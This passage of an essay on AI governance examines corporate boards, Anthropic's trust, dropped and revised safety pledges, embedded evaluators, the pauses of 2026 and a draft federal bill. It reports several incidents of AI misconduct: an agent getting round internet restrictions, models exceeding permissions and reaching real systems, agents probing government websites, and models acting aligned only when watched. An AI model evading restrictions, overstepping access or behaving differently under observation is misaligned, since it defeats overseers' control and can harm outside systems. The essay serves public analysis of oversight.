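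On paper this is a strong commitment, because two public officials who own no shares can hold OpenAI to it. But at the time of the agreement, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Outsiders also can't judge how much power the committee has until it publicly overrules OpenAI's executives.

Legal authority gives a board little control over a company if everyone who does the work can leave. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. It gave way within five days to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

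In November 2026 one of the two officials, California's attorney general Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested those claims yet, and the suit may rest on laws unrelated to the 2025 agreement.

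### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to what Saunders wants. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect and remove a majority of its directors. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, but the directors they choose could.

That makes the trust better suited to changing a company's direction over several years than to stopping a launch at short notice. If a company's safety lead convinced the trustees on Friday that Monday's launch was dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule the executives, or replace the directors over the weekend.

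Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Employees vote through a special class of shares, which the company allots almost entirely according to how much stock each person has pledged to charity. This gives staff a formal say in who controls the company, but they can overrule the trust only together with the founders. The employees with the most votes have also pledged the most stock to charities, which benefit from a high share price.

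Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though a drug company's chief executive knows a good deal about testing potentially deadly products. Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

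After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported that he told them it couldn't. He may have meant that Anthropic's trustees would act more predictably than OpenAI's board. But his answer would hardly have reassured investors if they had expected the trust to remove a chief executive suddenly over safety.

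### Safety frameworks and the dropped pledge

A safety framework is more specific than a corporate purpose. Saunders describes how staff influenced OpenAI's first framework. An early draft didn't rule out releasing a model that OpenAI knew posed a "Critical" risk, the highest level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the top two risk levels unless safeguards had lowered the risk, and OpenAI adopted it.

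That is a rare public example of staff winning a safety rule through ordinary discussion. The rule's weakness was that the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough and could override the Safety Advisory Group. Many, perhaps all, of the staff who had spoken up later left OpenAI.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally went further. Its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became too capable for their safeguards, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. According to the same essay, employees told one longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", an allusion to Ulysses. He had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he asked to be untied. Anthropic's board, however, could approve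 changes to its policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its safety policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. It replaced the old pledge with promises to report regularly on risk and publish a plan for improving its safeguards.

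The main objection is that the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when any company is most tempted to cut corners and staff most need the promise to hold. Employees who had described the policy as a mast could also feel misled, and some may have joined or stayed because of it. However, the original commitment to pause was only ever "implicit".

Still, there is a case for the condition. Saunders advises any company in a race to write down the conditions under which it would stop, and one of his is having a comfortable lead. A pledge that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure was also of little use, and an openly weaker one lets employees make an informed choice about staying. But Saunders adds that in a race you need accurate information about your rivals, so that you don't "race your own shadow". Anthropic judges its own lead, and it has an interest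 in thinking the race is close. The new pledge would be stronger if someone outside the company made that judgement.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The invented company could therefore avoid a penalty for breaking its rule in June by rewriting the rule in May.

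### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could make broken promises easier to detect. If they raised the chance of discovery at the invented company from 20% to 70%, breaking the January promise would cost it an expected $210 million, so it would wait for the tests.

Outside assessors used to have much less independence. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published findings. Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly check the final safeguards on an earlier model, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, as Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

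Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By 15 October, six employees of the evaluator METR had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

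OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table is based on the terms Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
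| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

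These terms are better than June's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI calls this a first phase.

But the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. In many cases OpenAI approves their team members and chooses which employees they may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

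According to Mowshowitz, the most serious gap is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may discover that a model is dangerous, but they would learn that OpenAI had broken a commitment only by accident.

Anthropic has kept most of its promise with one evaluator, METR, but its other partners still have more limited access. Even METR may have too few people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Models are also becoming harder to test. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Wright quotes, warned in September that models increasingly notice when someone is watching them, so they may seem aligned when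 they are not.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused work several times in 2026, but none of these devices clearly forced them to. The table's dates for OpenAI come from its own *Path to Astra* (2026) and press reports. Anthropic described its pauses in an August post and in its prospectus, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

| What the company did | Trigger | How long it lasted | What it released next |
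|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning in August | The Hugging Face intrusion and the safeguards it needed for Astra | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models in late September | An agent got round internet restrictions during training | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, by mid-November |
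| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do | OpenAI moved on to version 6.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments in the summer | Four models reached real computer systems during tests | Several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in September |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next base model | Fear that someone would steal the model or other secrets | At least six weeks | Claude Fable 5.2, by mid-November |

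The Associated Press gave a different reason for OpenAI's late-September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will give up revenue for safety. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, when it was seeking investors and Anthropic was about to list its shares. No law required it to wait. The cost is hard to estimate because customers could keep paying for the previous Astra, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its competitive position. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. According to Mowshowitz, that model matched Anthropic's newest on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another.

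Anthropic's delay to pretraining is weaker evidence, because the company was partly protecting its own property from a theft that might have cost it more than the delay. The delay could still eventually cost Anthropic billions of dollars if it held back the finished model by six weeks too, and the prospectus warned investors that pauses might delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals.

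Amodei has claimed a larger sacrifice. Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos models because of their hacking abilities, and at first gave access only to people defending computer systems. He said this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. Nobody outside the company can check how long the lead was. He was also replying to a critic of the dropped pledge, so he had a reason to give a high estimate.

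Staff influence is difficult to trace in any of these decisions. By September, employees at both companies were urging executives to pause, but the companies cited incidents and failed tests as their reasons. Safety staff probably had the most influence by running the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. This is less visible than a petition but may be more effective, because the results gave managers a specific fault to fix.

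These pauses are evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins. But they don't show that either company is bound to put safety before speed, because in each case executives saw a danger and decided when they had dealt with it. A commitment matters most when staff see a danger that executives don't, and that wasn't the situation in any of these cases.

### Who may order a halt?

A company that wants a safety commitment it can't reverse on its own can ask the government to impose one on it and its rivals. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and admit outside evaluators. If the bill passed, Anthropic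 couldn't rewrite those duties by itself, as it had rewritten its own policy. The dispute over the bill was about who could stop a model.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

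Wiblin explains how hard it would be to get an order under the draft. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally, take it to a single federal court in Washington and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. He thinks a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year might not count as imminent. The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, outside evaluations or incident reports, which would remove most of SB 53. Another clause seems meant to stop states from halting dangerous models, but a drafting error left it without effect.

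Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and that it followed a framework the company had published in June. Anthropic also had reason to fear giving officials broad power. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts that hostile officials might use such power to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research.

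Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought this might justify weaker shutdown powers. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but said it was weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments. He also objected that the government wouldn't license the evaluators, so developers could choose the least demanding ones, as Mowshowitz reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

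Others were harsher. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that the draft would make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, used Anthropic's June framework to criticize the company. In that framework, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals, and Bores judged the draft's rules to be weaker.

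Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. This seems a good answer to Anthropic's fear, because a judge would still stand between the company and a hostile official. It would also mean that one uninterested Commerce Secretary could no longer prevent a case from being heard. Fear of the federal government does little to explain why Anthropic wanted to weaken the states.

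Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and blamed poor communication. The company promised to revise the limits on state law, and said it would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown mechanisms. When Wiblin wrote, it had not offered to let states halt training or deployment, which suggests it was more willing to accept inspection than to give others a usable power to stop it.

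### The pledge on listing day

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in the statement, which Hindustan Times reproduced in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Unlike the February policy, this pledge has no exception for a close race. Taken literally, it is also stronger than the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier.

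Amodei argued, plausibly, that the listing made the pledge easier to keep. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, enough to cover its computing contract with SpaceXAI for more than two years. The founders' controlling share also protects the company from impatient shareholders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei can't use that share alone, because each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported.

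Anthropic can keep its word, but nobody outside the company can force it to. The trustees could eventually replace most of the board. Amodei's pledge depends on the company's confidence in the model, and although METR could publish evidence that a safeguard had failed, it couldn't show that he lacked that confidence. Five days after he made the pledge, Axios reported that employees doubted their leaders would put safety ahead of the race.

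Anthropic could make the pledge enforceable by naming the tests a model must pass and letting the trustees, who own no shares, decide whether it passes. The company might lose its lead if the trustees were too cautious, so it would need to give them expert staff and a deadline. It could also agree to wait six months before any weakening of the rules took effect. With that delay, the invented company could still have rewritten its rule in May, but the old rule would have applied to June's launch.
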